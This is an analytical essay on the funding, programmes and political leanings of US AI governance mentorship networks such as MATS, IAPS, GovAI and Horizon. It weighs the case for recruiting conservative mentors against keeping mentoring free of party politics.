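# The Political and Ideological Make-up of AI Governance Mentor Networks

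## AI governance mentors and the programmes they work in

AI governance is research and practical work on the laws, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Newcomers in the United States usually learn it from an experienced mentor who guides their project or career, either in a fellowship programme or informally. The field came to depend on such programmes partly because universities offered little training in it. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the donors behind much of this work, Campos and Schiff describe how early funders had no specialised degrees or established credentials to go by when they chose whom to back. The funders instead paid for online courses, forums and training cohorts.

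A mentor first gives the newcomer a project. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, publishes its mentors' descriptions of the work they want done. One mentor suspects that the government would end up as insurer of last resort after an AI disaster, and wants help designing a federal scheme that makes AI companies pay for the risks they create. Another offers projects on verifying AI treaties. Mentors then comment on the newcomer's plans and drafts, often within a day over the messaging service Slack, and some also give career advice.

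Introductions and references matter more later, when the newcomer looks for their next job. Several of the main programmes check references before they make an offer, and a mentor who has watched the newcomer work for three months is an obvious person to name. People move between programmes, and some mentors serve in more than one. Mauricio Baker, who studies the verification of AI agreements at the research organisation RAND and at Oxford, takes fellows at both MATS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The field's mentor network consists of its mentors and the employers, funders and contacts through which they help newcomers.

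### How the programmes work

Policy & Governance is one of MATS's seven tracks. Applicants first submit a general application to as many tracks as they like. Those who pass then apply to streams within a track. A stream is a research agenda led by one or more mentors, and MATS compares this stage to applying to PhD supervisors. Applicants then take further tests, which depend on what each stream's mentors ask for, and have interviews. Mentors therefore have a good deal of influence over who gets in.

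Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. Most mentors in the governance track offer about that much, either in one call of 45 minutes or an hour, or in two shorter meetings that add up to an hour. A few offer more. One stream, which covers AI incidents and open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), meets as a group two or three times a week.

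How projects are chosen varies more than the hours do. Some mentors may assign one. In a stream on coordination between China and the West, fellows receive a shortlist in the first week and choose a project in the second. Other mentors invite proposals. So fellows usually have some freedom within an agenda that the mentor wrote.

Research managers on the MATS staff also meet most fellows weekly to help when they get stuck. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium. In the governance track the result might be a policy memo, a comment on a proposed regulation or a journal article, and the intended readers include regulators, government AI institutes and the governance teams of AI companies. Fellows who show promise can apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months. Roughly 80 percent of applicants in recent cohorts got one.

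The IAPS fellowship resembles MATS but has closer ties to Washington. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, the think tank expects to take up to 45 fellows, who start with two weeks of training, briefings and networking in Washington and then spend ten weeks on a project. IAPS asks fellows which project and mentor they prefer, but the mentor makes the final decision. Each week, fellows meet their mentor and, separately, a coordinator who helps with careers and project management. Fellows on the research track write something publishable. The applied track suits people who want to practise policy work, and past fellows have run workshops and helped assess grant applications. The three-month stipend is $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, with $3,000 more for those who work from Washington or London.

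The mentors IAPS featured from its 2026 cohort have fairly varied backgrounds. Amanda El-Dakhakhni held policy and legal roles in the Senate, a US Attorney's Office and the White House, and advised companies such as Uber. Onni Aarne has degrees in computer and data science from Helsinki and works on policy for AI chips. IAPS lists their jobs and degrees but not their politics, which is one reason outsiders find the network's political leaning hard to measure.

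GovAI, a think tank that began at Yale University in 2016, runs a three-month fellowship in Washington with a $21,000 stipend. Fellows meet a supervisor weekly and choose their own topic after two weeks of exploring the field. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describes the programme as bipartisan and notes that the organisation's staff, alumni and affiliates include people with experience at the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, two think tanks on the right.

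The Horizon Fellowship instead aims to get people with technical knowledge into policy jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, gives the reasoning: government hires slowly and pays scientists much less than companies do, and fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs take government jobs.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) has the timetable for the next cohort. From January to March 2027, fellows train part-time and remotely in how the federal government works and in skills such as memo writing, ending with a weekend in Washington with people who already work in technology policy. In April and May they decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most start full-time work in a federal agency, congressional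 office or think tank in the summer. Placements last six months for junior fellows and a year for the others, with the possibility of a second term. Horizon pays salaries of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows.

The host organisation directs the work, so a Horizon fellow's everyday mentor is someone at, say, the Department of Commerce or on the staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. That person need not have any link to the rest of the network. Horizon, which has a policy of party neutrality, shapes the fellow mainly before the placement, through training and introductions.

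Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows full-time since 2022, with another 35 in the 2026 cohort, according to its job advertisement on MisuJob. It reports that over 90 percent of alumni have gone on to full-time roles in policy and government, though people who apply for such a fellowship already want such a career. Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows when the programme was smaller, and all of them said it had a real effect on their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers with confidence.

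### Who pays

Much of the money comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, and the movement concentrated at first on cost-effective giving to people in extreme poverty. Its leading thinkers then came to give more weight to future generations, and so to anything that might prevent those generations from existing. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, writes that by 2019 they considered rogue AI the most pressing threat of that kind. (Justen works at a journalism centre that EA money supports, as he discloses.)

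Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of its money.

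Other donors were funding work on AI risk before EA donors did. Peter Thiel, an investor who later backed Donald Trump, was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was among the earliest organisations to work on the risk of human extinction from AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a sharp criticism of the institute in 2012, but over the following years he came to take the risk seriously.

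Campos and Schiff place the turning point in 2015 and 2016, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute and influence began to pass from the older institute to people from the EA movement. The newcomers were less pessimistic about making AI safe and expected AI to advance gradually, which made it more plausible that governance could keep up. Karnofsky built a grant programme on AI risk at Open Philanthropy from 2016, although Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its first support for the field to 2015. By 2023 the programme had given $330 million. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it quickly expanded its grants for policy and governance, as the wider movement turned from mainly technical research towards government.

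The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from 2026, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, while the next largest funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million. On these figures, Coefficient supplied a little over 70 percent of what the listed funders gave. The estimates are rough and count some money twice. They are also hard to reconcile with Justen's total for Coefficient of just over $530 million since 2016. The bulletin adds up public grants from two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general, so it probably counts a broader range of grants than Justen does.

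The bulletin forecasts that in 2026 Coefficient's giving will rise to $1 billion while its share falls to somewhat over half, mainly because Longview is growing and the OpenAI Foundation is entering with about $250 million. This decline does not mean that the field is moving away from EA to the same degree, since Longview received early operating support from Coefficient.

The same donors appear in the accounts of the programmes themselves:

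- **IAPS:** Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) gives the sum of $11,510,081 over two years, for general support, from April 2025.
- **MATS:** Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2025) covers two grants that total $2,321,550, for the research projects of the winter 2024–25 cohort alone.
- **Horizon:** the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* have Good Ventures as the largest donor, with $11,837,990 in 2023.

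Horizon's more recent income is harder to trace. In 2024 it received about $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage giving accounts for donors, whose names need not appear in the filings. It is unclear how much of that money, if any, came from EA donors.

### The political setting

People on the American right disagree about AI. The tech right consists of Republicans and allied investors and founders who favour fast AI development and light regulation. Justen's examples are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI in 2025.

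National conservatives put nation, family and religion first and often distrust large technology companies. They overlap with what Justen calls the MAGA base, whose leading voices include Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. The base's complaints about AI include lost jobs and harm to children. In July 2025 the tech right tried to penalise states that regulate AI. Bannon and several Republican politicians fought the measure alongside Democrats, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

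Defence hawks see AI mainly as a contest with China. Like many AI safety advocates, they have argued for strict export controls on advanced chips. The tech right would rather sell chips widely so that other countries build on American technology. Justen doubts that the hawks form a distinct camp, because nearly everyone in Washington says their own preferred policy will beat China. A programme that wants to recruit conservatives therefore has to decide which kinds it wants.

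President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters chose the whole House and about a third of the Senate for the Congress that sits from January 2027.

Many of the field's mentors come from effective altruism, universities or the centre-left, and people who know the field disagree about whether that is a problem. Some see it as a practical weakness and want programmes to fix it by recruiting conservative mentors. Others want mentoring to stay out of party politics altogether, so that newcomers learn the subject and nobody asks how their mentor votes. The most hostile critics see the network, with its common funders and shared ideas about catastrophe, as a means of spreading an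 ideology.

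## The case for recruiting conservative mentors

People who want more conservatives to teach AI governance start from how Washington makes policy. Different advocates supply different parts of the argument, which in full runs roughly like this:

1. AI policy in the United States needs support from both parties if it is to last.
2. Each party trusts its own people more than it trusts outsiders.
3. Newcomers pick up arguments, vocabulary and contacts from those who train them.
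4. So a field whose mentors nearly all come from one side will keep producing people whom half of Washington will not hear.

Recent history supports the view that AI policy needs both parties. Biden's executive order on AI required no Republican votes, and it lasted about fifteen months. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since early 2010. Until January 2029, even a Democratic Congress would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In September 2026, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Sources in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* thought it was the only realistic chance of passing such a law before the midterms. In early October, the bill still looked far from a deal,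 according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026).

Newcomers may also learn from their mentors, since mentors help select fellows, comment on their drafts and act as references. It is harder to say how much of their own politics mentors pass on.

The argument depends most on the claim that each party trusts its own people. If Republican staffers will listen to anyone who knows the subject and can explain it in terms they care about, left-leaning mentors can teach newcomers to do that, and programmes do not need to recruit new mentors.

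Some evidence supports recruiting conservative mentors. Raw Story, a left-leaning outlet, reported in *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) that Republicans in Congress scoffed at apocalyptic warnings about AI as a money grab. They seem to have judged the warnings partly by the motives of the people who gave them. Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has also attacked effective altruism (EA) by name for promoting AI "doom". A fellow whose CV lists several EA-funded programmes may therefore start at a disadvantage in a Republican office.

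Other evidence suggests the messenger matters less. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) used the AI model Claude to score statements by members of Congress about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. It found no obvious partisan split in how seriously members took AGI, although the parties differed at the extremes over the risk of extinction. The roughly 20 members who took AGI most seriously included the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Rick Crawford, a Republican from Arkansas. However, Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, and members' opinions reveal little about who convinced them.

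An advocate who had spoken with Republican staffers in 2025 offered another explanation for their caution. He thought they were waiting to learn the administration's position and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk. This also shows trust in their own side, but a conservative mentor could do little about it.

### AE Studio's briefings

The most detailed first-hand account of briefing Republicans comes from AE Studio, an AI consultancy with about 160 staff. It spends its profits on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The company had surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists and found almost no conservatives among them. Shortly after Trump's election in November 2024, it published *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which describes its meetings with Republican members of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff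 and think-tank researchers.

AE Studio began its briefings with the technology, explaining that developers do not fully understand what happens inside their models and describing how models improve as companies scale them up. It also gave examples of poor security at the major labs and of Chinese theft of American technology. The conversation turned to policy only after listeners had taken this in, and by then, AE Studio reports, they were proposing measures themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute and preparations for AGI at the Pentagon. The company presented alignment as a way to conserve what people value and to keep America ahead. It cited as a precedent Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who insisted on planning for nuclear war when most people would not think about it.

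AE Studio found lawmakers receptive when its staff approached them as "authentically in-group". It concluded that the field needed "more genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" to explain AI to lawmakers.

This is AE Studio's own account, and the company doesn't name the lawmakers or say how many it met or how many stayed unconvinced. No left-leaning group gave the same briefing for comparison, so the technical explanation or the material on China may have done most to persuade them. AE Studio also had something to gain, because it works on neglected approaches to alignment and its clearest request to lawmakers was for a public and private effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to fund such approaches. The company acknowledges this in a footnote, writing that it was at first reluctant to make the request for that reason.

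By February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that the subject should be AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Rosenblatt (2025), AE Studio's chief executive, wrote in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that policymakers in Washington now took advanced AI seriously but had grown wary of anything that sounded likely to slow it down. In response, he presented alignment mainly as a way to make better products and asked others in the field to treat "us conservatives as equal partners".

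Rosenblatt has easily found conservative audiences. He discussed DeepSeek on a podcast from City Journal (2025), a conservative magazine. On another podcast, Chicks on the Right, he said he was probably one of fewer than ten conservatives in AI alignment and called for much more intellectual leadership from conservatives. In a newspaper column, he asked that any Manhattan Project for AI give alignment the same priority as capabilities. AE Studio now reports working with senior officials in Congress, the White House and defence agencies, and three government marketplaces list its research as eligible for contracts.

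The company does appear to have access, but it is much less clear that the access has changed policy. In 2024 AE Studio thought Trump was probably sympathetic to the basic concern. In September 2026, after the heads of the major AI companies had called for a slowdown and federal legislation, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). Other Republicans have moved the opposite way. In October Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue".

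AE Studio's insistence on genuine conservatives looks sensible given what happened to Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces the campaign to a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it brought left and right together in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally, who said that the two sides had different ways of working and a different "lexicon".

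Even after the relaunch, some Trump allies suspected that the group was a front for EA money. The Bull Moose Project, a right-wing advocacy group, accused the movement as a whole of hiring enough Republicans to look bipartisan while its donors, staff and agenda stayed Democratic. Kremer denied having taken any of Moskovitz's money and said that Humans First had become independent before she joined. Conservative mentors in an EA-funded programme could expect similar questions. They would have a better answer if they had already built a reputation elsewhere and had a real say in what the programme taught.

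### Miller's talk to national conservatives

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, many of them staff in the Trump administration. Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than all of humanity, would ruin five things his listeners cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

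He dealt with extinction first, but fairly briefly. Many people find it too speculative or too distant, he said, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if the industry got the future it wants:

- **Education:** AI tutors would teach children the values of the companies that made them, which he took to be those of the secular Bay Area left.
- **Work:** AI systems would cross the nation's "digital borders" like immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate. Families would come to depend on welfare, and husbands would no longer be breadwinners.
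- **Marriage:** young people who got used to an ideal artificial partner would find no human good enough.
- **Religion:** developers with no faith of their own were building a false god.

Miller wanted a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, backed by strict regulation and treaties, and wanted people to shun anyone who tried to build it. In response to the worry that China would carry on regardless, he argued that the United States and China were racing towards the same disaster, and that neither would have a reason to continue once both saw this.

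AE Studio had told Republicans almost the reverse, that alignment required no slowdown and would help America win the race. It hoped that Marc Andreessen and investors like him might fund the work, whereas Miller counts Andreessen among the people to defeat. A newcomer who trained under Rosenblatt would probably do well with defence hawks and perhaps with some of the tech right, while one who trained under Miller would have a better chance with national conservatives. Programmes that decide to recruit a conservative therefore still have to choose which kind.

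Miller said the talk went well. He got good questions, and conservative media followed up, including an interviewer from Steve Bannon's *War Room*. *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* excerpts a report from The Verge, which describes Miller later berating Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, over how little the AI industry shares with national conservatism. Nearly all the speakers were deeply suspicious of the tech industry, and by the end nobody seemed to agree with Sankar. Miller was speaking to people who already disliked AI companies, so it is hard to know whether he changed any minds.

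Miller then posted the text on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It received 93 points, well above his other recent posts, but only nine comments. The excerpts from The Verge caused more argument on LessWrong, a site popular with AI safety researchers. One reader objected that Miller did not represent Trump's supporters because he already belonged to the AI safety community. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the applause, but a weak objection to him as a mentor, since a mentor has to know the field.

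Another reader thought that Trump's movement ran on loyalty to one man. If Trump embraced AI, the reader predicted, most of these allies would disappear, and many of the rest would be content with a chatbot that shared their politics. Events have partly contradicted this prediction. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president in May 2026 to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, although the prevailing view in the White House favoured light regulation. In September, *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) found that AI still divided the right. Bannon's faction has held to its position, but Republicans in Congress have more to lose by opposing the president, so it is less certain that they would do the same.

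### Are EA's values too liberal?

The idea of reaching out to Republicans predates the current alarm about AI. Around 2020, a contributor to the EA Forum argued that the movement needed some thoughtful Republicans because presidents appoint the people who run federal agencies, down to about the fifth level by one rule of thumb. Republicans could expect to hold the presidency about half the time, and the movement's ideas would have no good route into those administrations if every effective altruist in politics was a Democrat or a non-partisan official. The contributor wanted a few ambitious people who accepted EA's basic premise and had Republican values and networks, not a mass campaign.

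In an earlier post, from Trump's first term, a liberal gave advice on making conservatives comfortable. The advice was to assume that a conservative might be in the audience, be careful with jokes about Trump voters and creationists, and avoid holding every event on a Sunday morning. The writer would not compromise on honesty or on using transgender people's preferred pronouns. A commenter thought contempt for conservative culture, such as guns, big trucks and suburban family life, was a bigger problem than disagreement about policy.

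One critic on the forum doubted that manners could do much, because EA's values are liberal at root. The critic drew on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that conservatives give more weight than liberals to tradition, authority and purity. The critic argued that effective altruists may want to keep a tradition because it makes people happier, but do not value it for its own sake, and that they hold that a stranger in Africa matters as much as a neighbour. The critic wrote that such a movement attracts only unusual conservatives, some of them obsessed with race and IQ, and that their presence drives other people away.

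This seems largely right as a forecast of who will join effective altruism, but working in AI governance requires less agreement. A conservative can want advanced AI kept under human control because he loves his country or fears God, and can teach a newcomer how to draft a bill without having any view on charity in Africa. Miller's talk did not rely on EA's moral premises. The objection is somewhat stronger if programmes look for conservatives mainly among people already close to EA. These conservatives are the easiest to find, but probably the least like the Republicans whom newcomers will need to persuade.

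### More than a deciding vote?

After the conference, another LessWrong reader asked what national conservatives would contribute. The reader argued that most of their complaints, such as lost jobs, threats to Christianity and the suppression of conservative opinion online, had little to do with keeping advanced AI under control. The reader did not expect them to support technical safety research, and thought people who wanted to leave the United Nations were unlikely to press for joint controls with China on computing power. Democrats mostly shared the positions on which national conservatives and safety advocates agreed, such as resisting talk of an arms race. The reader concluded that national conservatives would be useful as occasional tie-breakers, but that the tech right had more power.

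A participant in the same discussion replied that allies do not have to agree about everything, and that he would be happy if conservatives opposed building AGI for whatever reason. Republican votes can also be decisive. When the Senate voted in July 2025 on the measure to penalise states that regulate AI, Democrats and their allies held 47 of the 100 seats and could not have removed it alone. Some Republicans had come round to AI safety the month before, as a ten-year ban on AI regulation loomed, according to Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*. The safety group Public First Action announced $15 million to support Republican lawmakers who back guardrails, including Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

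Conservatives also have some policy ideas to offer. Bolt (2026), in *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like*, proposes holding AI companies accountable through existing tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them. The aim is close to that of the MATS mentor who wants AI companies to pay for the risks they create, but relying on existing law should be easier to defend to Republicans who dislike new agencies. At the conference, Michael Toscano, director of the Family First Technology Initiative, proposed working with labour unions because they have long experience with technological change.

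An alliance with populists is less certain to last. Hashim argues in *AI populism's safety problem* that the populist wave may be the only way for extinction risk to get political attention, but calls the foundations of a lasting coalition "shaky". The right had no agreed position on AI in January 2026, when Bannon called the contest over it "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*). A programme that took all its conservative mentors from one faction could find a few years later that it had backed the losing side.

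## The case for keeping party politics out of mentoring

On the second view, mentors should teach newcomers the subject and the craft of policy work and leave the politics to whichever office takes them on, because a programme that never sided with a faction could not be tied to the losing one.

The main argument is that voters should decide policy through the officials they elect, and staff work for those officials. A newcomer who can explain how companies test a model, or draft a clear memo, is useful to both Republicans and Democrats. If the mentor also passes on one party's conclusions, the newcomer becomes less useful to employers in the other party. Hosts can judge political fit themselves, and they know what they need better than any programme does.

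Washington is also short of people who know AI. In October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to Irwin (2026) in the newsletter *Transformer*. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, was about to become the first and wanted someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security. Founders Pledge quotes Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, alongside a milder complaint from Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state. If offices lack knowledge of AI, well-trained newcomers should find openings in both parties.

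This limits the claim that each party trusts its own people, but doesn't refute it. AE Studio's staff had one meeting to win over a lawmaker, so it helped to be visibly on the same side. A fellow who works in an office for a year can earn trust by doing the job. Neutral mentoring therefore looks better suited to future staffers than to future advocates.

### Horizon's policy and placements

The clearest example of the neutral approach is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays people with technical knowledge to work in government offices and think tanks. It told the Washington Examiner that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions" and that the host organisation drives each fellow's work (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). It also says it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment.

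Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon has a written policy of working independently of its donors. It also refuses money from anyone who seems to want the fellowship to produce a specific policy outcome. Zwetsloot wanted fellows who were humble, committed to public service and varied in their perspectives, though Horizon sets no quota for views.

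Most fellows also receive several offers, according to Binghamton University, so few should have to work for a party they oppose.

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Examiner did not say what period the count covers. An earlier report by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, said that Horizon was paying the salaries of staff for Democratic Senator Martin Heinrich and Republican Senator Mike Rounds.

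A fairly small share of the programme's fellows seems to go to Congress. If the Examiner's count is complete, fewer than one in five of the more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 went there. Others went to the Departments of Defense, Commerce, State, and Health and Human Services, and to the White House. The think tanks in the programme include the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as RAND, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment.

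TechCongress, a separate programme that places technologists in Congress, says it sends equal numbers of fellows to Democratic and Republican offices. Its *Where They're Serving* puts the 2026 cohort at 15, so that year's split was presumably eight to seven.

Horizon's nine-to-six split is also close to even. If a coin toss had decided each of the 15 placements, the split would have been at least that uneven about 61 percent of the time. Republicans have also controlled the House since January 2023 and the Senate since January 2025, and Irwin explains that the majority party hires most of the committee experts. A programme that ignored party would probably have placed a few more fellows with Republicans in those years.

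The same reasoning suggests that the party balance will shift whenever control of a chamber changes. Horizon's next cohort looks for hosts a few months into a new Congress, and may well lean towards whichever party then runs the committees, even if Horizon changes nothing.

### Hosts, teachers and funders

The placements count against the strongest version of the case for recruiting conservatives, which is that half of Washington will not listen to anyone from this network. Republican offices accepted staff from an organisation whose links to EA were public knowledge. But Horizon paid the salaries, and an office may be less selective about staff it does not have to pay. Republican offices later hiring these fellows with their own money would be stronger evidence. The Washington Examiner reports that many fellows get full-time offers from their hosts or elsewhere in government, but does not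 break the offers down by party.

The list of hosts is much less informative about who does the teaching. Horizon also runs a nine-month online programme for people who want to enter AI policy. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) promises each participant a mentor from among experienced practitioners, including Horizon's fellows, its alumni and other professionals in its network. A newcomer could learn the job entirely from people in one circle before working for a Republican senator. Two of Horizon's leaders, including Zwetsloot, came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. This does not show that the training is slanted, and the circle should broaden as fellows who have worked for Republicans become mentors. Founders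 Pledge also describes Horizon's advisory board as bipartisan.

Horizon says that its donors, like its fellows, span the ideological spectrum. That may be true of the list of donors but misleading about where most of the money comes from. Open Philanthropy gave the initial $2.9 million, and Good Ventures was still the largest donor in 2023. The Chronicle of Philanthropy names two other early supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, but does not give the amounts.

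The evidence about what fellows believe is only anecdotal. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on EA, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. One fellow knocked on doors for Trump's 2024 campaign before he joined the staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*. His case shows that supporting Trump does not rule an applicant out, but it doesn't show how many fellows support him.

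A neutral programme still has to choose its subjects. In 2023 most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, two fields in which EA donors see a risk of catastrophe. Once the fellows were placed, though, their work included subjects far removed from catastrophe, such as technology infrastructure in Africa and checking AI tools for fairness.

### The complaint that neutrality dilutes the mission

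Some journalists accuse Horizon of bringing EA's fears into Congress, but some people who hold those fears complain that it does not. Samin, who ran a one-man AI safety fund, wrote on the EA Forum (*Samin's Shortform*) that Horizon's people were "not x-risk-pilled", meaning not convinced that existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future) should come first. Samin thought many people in the field had not realised this.

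The complaint matters to anyone who gives Horizon money or time to prevent extinction, because a neutral programme may spend both on people who then work on something else, or even on training opponents. In the LessWrong discussion of the same post, *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, one commenter believed that some fellows were making the risk worse, because many people think good technology policy means rules that do not hold back the growth of technology companies.

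Michael Dickens had tried to check this a year earlier. For Dickens (2024), in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, the test was the work that Horizon itself highlighted. He found six items that looked relevant to AI and asked whether each would reduce existential risk:

- **Perhaps slightly useful:** risk management standards for a federal agency, work on detecting AI "fingerprints", and an article on the European Union's AI Act.
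- **Irrelevant:** tools for auditing AI systems for equity.
- **Probably harmful:** an article arguing that people should not worry about existential risk, and work on autonomous cyber defence, which might make AI more capable.

Dickens concluded, with just 55 percent confidence, that the world would be better off without Horizon, and he had spent only an hour or two on each organisation he reviewed. Published work is also a poor sample of what fellows do, since a staffer's advice to a senator rarely becomes public. Still, his review makes it hard to believe that Horizon produces a steady stream of public work on extinction.

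The evidence about fellows' beliefs is weaker still. When a reader asked what the claim was based on, Samin cited conversations with many people, some at Horizon and some who knew people there. Another reader had met one fellow, a couple of years before, who did not care about existential risk. Samin later added that several people had got in touch to report different experiences with a minority of Horizon's people. One critic wrote to Horizon to ask and received no reply. He admitted that a reply would not have settled much, because he had made it obvious which answer he wanted.

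The best reply on the EA Forum was that Horizon has never claimed to be about existential risk, and that it would be a worse organisation if it secretly were. The commenter suggested that donors should instead ask how closely general expertise in technology policy correlates with the outcomes they want. They might reasonably find the link weak, or even negative. But the commenter argued that no institute openly devoted to existential risk could place fellows nearly as well. This seems right, because an office that lets an outside organisation pay one of its staff has to believe that the staffer works for the office.

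A commenter on LessWrong objected that the test reveals little about what a person would do, because almost anyone can say that existential risk is important. The commenter proposed asking what a fellow would tell a senator who wanted to know about AI, whether the fellow could discuss a serious text on the subject with a staffer for 15 minutes, and what the fellow would work on if free to choose. Another participant replied that the field had often lost money to people who professed concern about safety, because funders had not asked whether those people thought AI might kill everyone and treated that risk as a top priority.

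These positions are closer than they sound, since the question about a free choice helps a mentor learn someone's priorities without asking which party they support. A mentor can also teach the arguments for and against taking extinction risk seriously. Some newcomers will be unconvinced, and donors who cannot accept that would do better to fund a programme that states its purpose openly.

### Choosing mentors by party

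Recruiting mentors by party also raises ethical concerns, because a programme has to learn its mentors' politics. Public profiles usually list jobs and degrees, so the programme would have to ask people or guess from their past employers. A career official who expects to serve presidents of both parties has good reason not to answer, because the label could stay with them after the mentoring ends. People with mixed views would have to pick a side, and newcomers might conclude that they need a party label too.

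A mentor recruited as "the conservative" may also become a token. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who studied the few women in a corporate sales force in the 1970s, found that members of a very small minority attract extra scrutiny and that colleagues treat them as representatives of their group. A lone conservative mentor could face similar treatment. Fellows might ask for help with phrasing but go elsewhere for advice on substance, and no single person can represent the views of both Marc Andreessen and Steve Bannon. Outsiders may suspect tokenism, as the Bull Moose Project already does. The problem should shrink if a programme has several conservative mentors who disagree with one another and help choose the fellows.

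The law only partly restricts party politics in mentoring. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 bars federal agencies from favouring or penalising career staff because of their party, and the Hatch Act forbids federal employees to campaign on duty. A career official who mentors a fellow at work can therefore explain how a rule is made but cannot promote a candidate. Members of Congress, by contrast, can and routinely do hire staff by party.

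Charities with 501(c)(3) tax status may not support or oppose candidates and may do only limited lobbying, but they can seek out conservative views. The career grants that Horizon Institute for Public Service offered in 2025 excluded lobbying, campaign work, and any job at a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby much more freely.

Local employment law may matter more. Federal discrimination law does not protect the political views of private employees, but the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act covers political affiliation, which it defines as belonging to or endorsing a party. A programme in Washington that chose paid staff by party registration would take a legal risk. It is less clear how the act applies to volunteer mentors.

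People who want more conservative mentors can fairly reply that programmes tend to find mentors through people they already know, so a programme that never asks about politics will probably keep whatever lean it has. But it could look for people who have worked for a Republican committee or served in a Trump administration without asking how anyone votes. That experience is a qualification because such people know how those offices work.

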